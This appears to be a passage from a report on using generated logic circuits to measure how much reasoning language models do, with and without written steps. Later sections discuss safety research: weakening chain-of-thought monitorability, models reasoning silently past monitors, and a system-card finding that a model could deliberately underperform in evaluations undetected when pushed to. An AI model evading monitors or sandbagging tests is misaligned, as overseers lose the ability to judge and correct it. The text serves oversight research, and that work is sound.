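The argument applies at least as well to circuits. Evaluating a 500-gate circuit requires no ideas beyond those needed for a 5-gate circuit, so a threshold measured with written reasoning is best read as how much simple, connected work a model can do correctly. That is worth knowing, but calling it "reasoning ability" risks the confusion that Zhou and colleagues describe.

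The line between reasoning and volume is partly a matter of judgement. The ratings for River Crossing include a demand for understanding other minds, although the puzzle only has formal rules about who may be with whom. Volume also doesn't measure depth, which matters a lot when a model can't write anything down.

Predictions are also more accurate with separate scales. Zhou and colleagues trained programs to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.84, compared with 0.73 for programs that had only one overall difficulty rating. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, they scored between 0.75 and 0.81 with all the scales and about 0.70 with the single rating. If one difficulty rating loses that much information, a single circuit threshold probably does too.

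How much a circuit score indicates about other abilities depends on how strongly those abilities are correlated with each other, and researchers disagree about this. Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier studies of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. One found a single general factor, which would make almost any good test informative about the others. The other found three factors, which its researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

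A model that can evaluate a 1,000-gate circuit may still miscount objects in a photograph. Difficulty for people is a poor guide to which abilities go together in a model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did much worse on counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

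### Occasional and dependable success

Kelly and colleagues also measured how consistently models succeed by asking each question six times. If a model was right five times out of six, its accuracy on a single try was 83%. Any four of those six tries would include at least one right answer, but all four would be right in only 5 of the 15 possible sets, or a third. The strictest score multiplies the chance of getting all four tries right across the four questions in a group, which gives the probability that all 16 tries succeed.

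The table compares that score with what one would expect if errors were equally likely on every try.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 tries right | Expected from evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The first and last models differ by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every try has to succeed. But all three models did far better than the predictions in the last column, because they repeatedly missed the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

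Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so their absolute figures don't apply to everyday use. But the figures show that average accuracy predicts dependability poorly, so the tester has to measure dependability by running the same circuits several times.

The circuit depth a model can handle can vary widely with the success rate required. If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each gate, half of its runs will be free of mistakes at 693 gates, 90% at 105 gates and 99% at 10 gates. The right success rate to require depends on the consequences of an error.

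Occasional success is enough if answers are easy to check. If a model writes a working program half the time, the user can ask for several, test them and discard the ones that fail. Occasional success is also the relevant standard for assessing a dangerous ability, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Reliability matters when nobody checks the result, or when each task depends on the one before. A model that completes each task 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 in a row, while one that completes each task 99% of the time has an 82% chance. For yes/no circuits, a tester could report both the depth at which accuracy falls to 75% and the greatest depth at which it is still above 99%. The second depth takes more questions to measure, because showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% requires at least 299 different circuits, even if the model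 gets every one right.

### Uses in safety research

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe reading models' written reasoning for dangerous plans as a promising but imperfect way to oversee them. They warn that it may be fragile, because a developer could weaken it through ordinary decisions about how to build or train a model.

There are signs that this is happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

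One such property is a model's need to write out its steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI had found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates a time horizon of 8 minutes to an hour on a broader set of tasks, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end is above the 7 minutes that researchers had projected for 2028 from the same tasks. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. With a circuit generator, the tester could have kept increasing the depth until Astra failed. Circuits would also be a suitable test because Astra's clearest gains were on tasks with many dependent steps, such as chains of lookups.

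A rising answer-only threshold would be an early warning that a model can do more without writing out its steps. Tracking the threshold would take little effort, since a tester can run the same generator on every new model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the properties that oversight depends on are not routinely tracked.

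A circuit score would still be an incomplete warning that a model is hard to monitor, because it doesn't measure how well the model can control what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses that control and ability without written reasoning as two indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

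A circuit threshold can also help researchers design experiments on oversight. To test whether a monitor can spot a hidden goal by reading a model's reasoning, they need circuits well beyond the model's answer-only threshold, as they do when editing steps. On shallower circuits, the model may not need the reasoning it writes, and that reasoning may give a monitor no useful information.

The answer-only threshold doesn't apply to plans, because nobody knows how many gates correspond to one step in a plan to deceive someone, and a model may have had more practice with one kind of task than the other. Opaque serial depth doesn't help much, because its upper limits are far higher than anything models have managed in tests. Some harmful decisions also take very few steps. For example, "If this is a test, answer wrongly" has the form of a single gate, so no realistic threshold would rule it out.

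### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that answers wrongly on purpose will score below its real ability. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model could do this in evaluations without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI adds in its safety overview that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The results are good evidence that a model can hide its ability, but much weaker evidence that Astra does so unprompted.

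A model can't reach depth 24 by holding back, so a high score is still good evidence of ability, provided the tester has ruled out shortcuts and tools. A low score gives only a lower bound on ability, because the model may have held back. This complicates the safety uses, where the reassuring result is a low answer-only threshold, which a model could fake.

Yes/no questions sometimes expose a crude attempt to underperform on purpose. A model that guesses on 100 questions will get 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the model either misread the rule or worked out the answers and reversed them. But a model that deliberately guessed on every circuit beyond depth 6 would produce the same curve as one that couldn't solve those circuits.

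A tester can try to raise the score by changing the prompt or by presenting the circuits as part of an ordinary task. With an open model, the tester can also train it briefly on correct answers. If the threshold rises sharply after this training, the model may have been performing below its ability, though it may also have learned quickly.

### Examples of claims

The table covers the model discussed earlier, which reached depth 24 with written reasoning and depth 6 without it. Both thresholds are at 75% accuracy, and the model had no tools.

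| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The model does much better than guessing on these circuits at depth 24 when it writes out its steps | Yes |
| It has improved on an earlier model that reached depth 12 | Yes for these circuits, if the test conditions were the same. If its developer trained it on the generator, the improvement may go no further |
| It can be relied on at depth 24 | No, because it gets a quarter of the answers wrong |
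| It can't solve deeper circuits | No. It might with a larger output budget, and a program could do it easily |
| It reasons better than a model that reached depth 18 | No. The order could change on another task, as it did between the grid and variables tasks |
| It can carry out a 24-step project | No. A project's steps are different work, and the model may have to choose them itself |
| It can do at least some computation without writing | Yes, if the tester has ruled out hidden reasoning |
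| It can't plan anything harmful without writing it down | No. The score is a lower bound, and circuit depth has no known conversion into steps of a plan |
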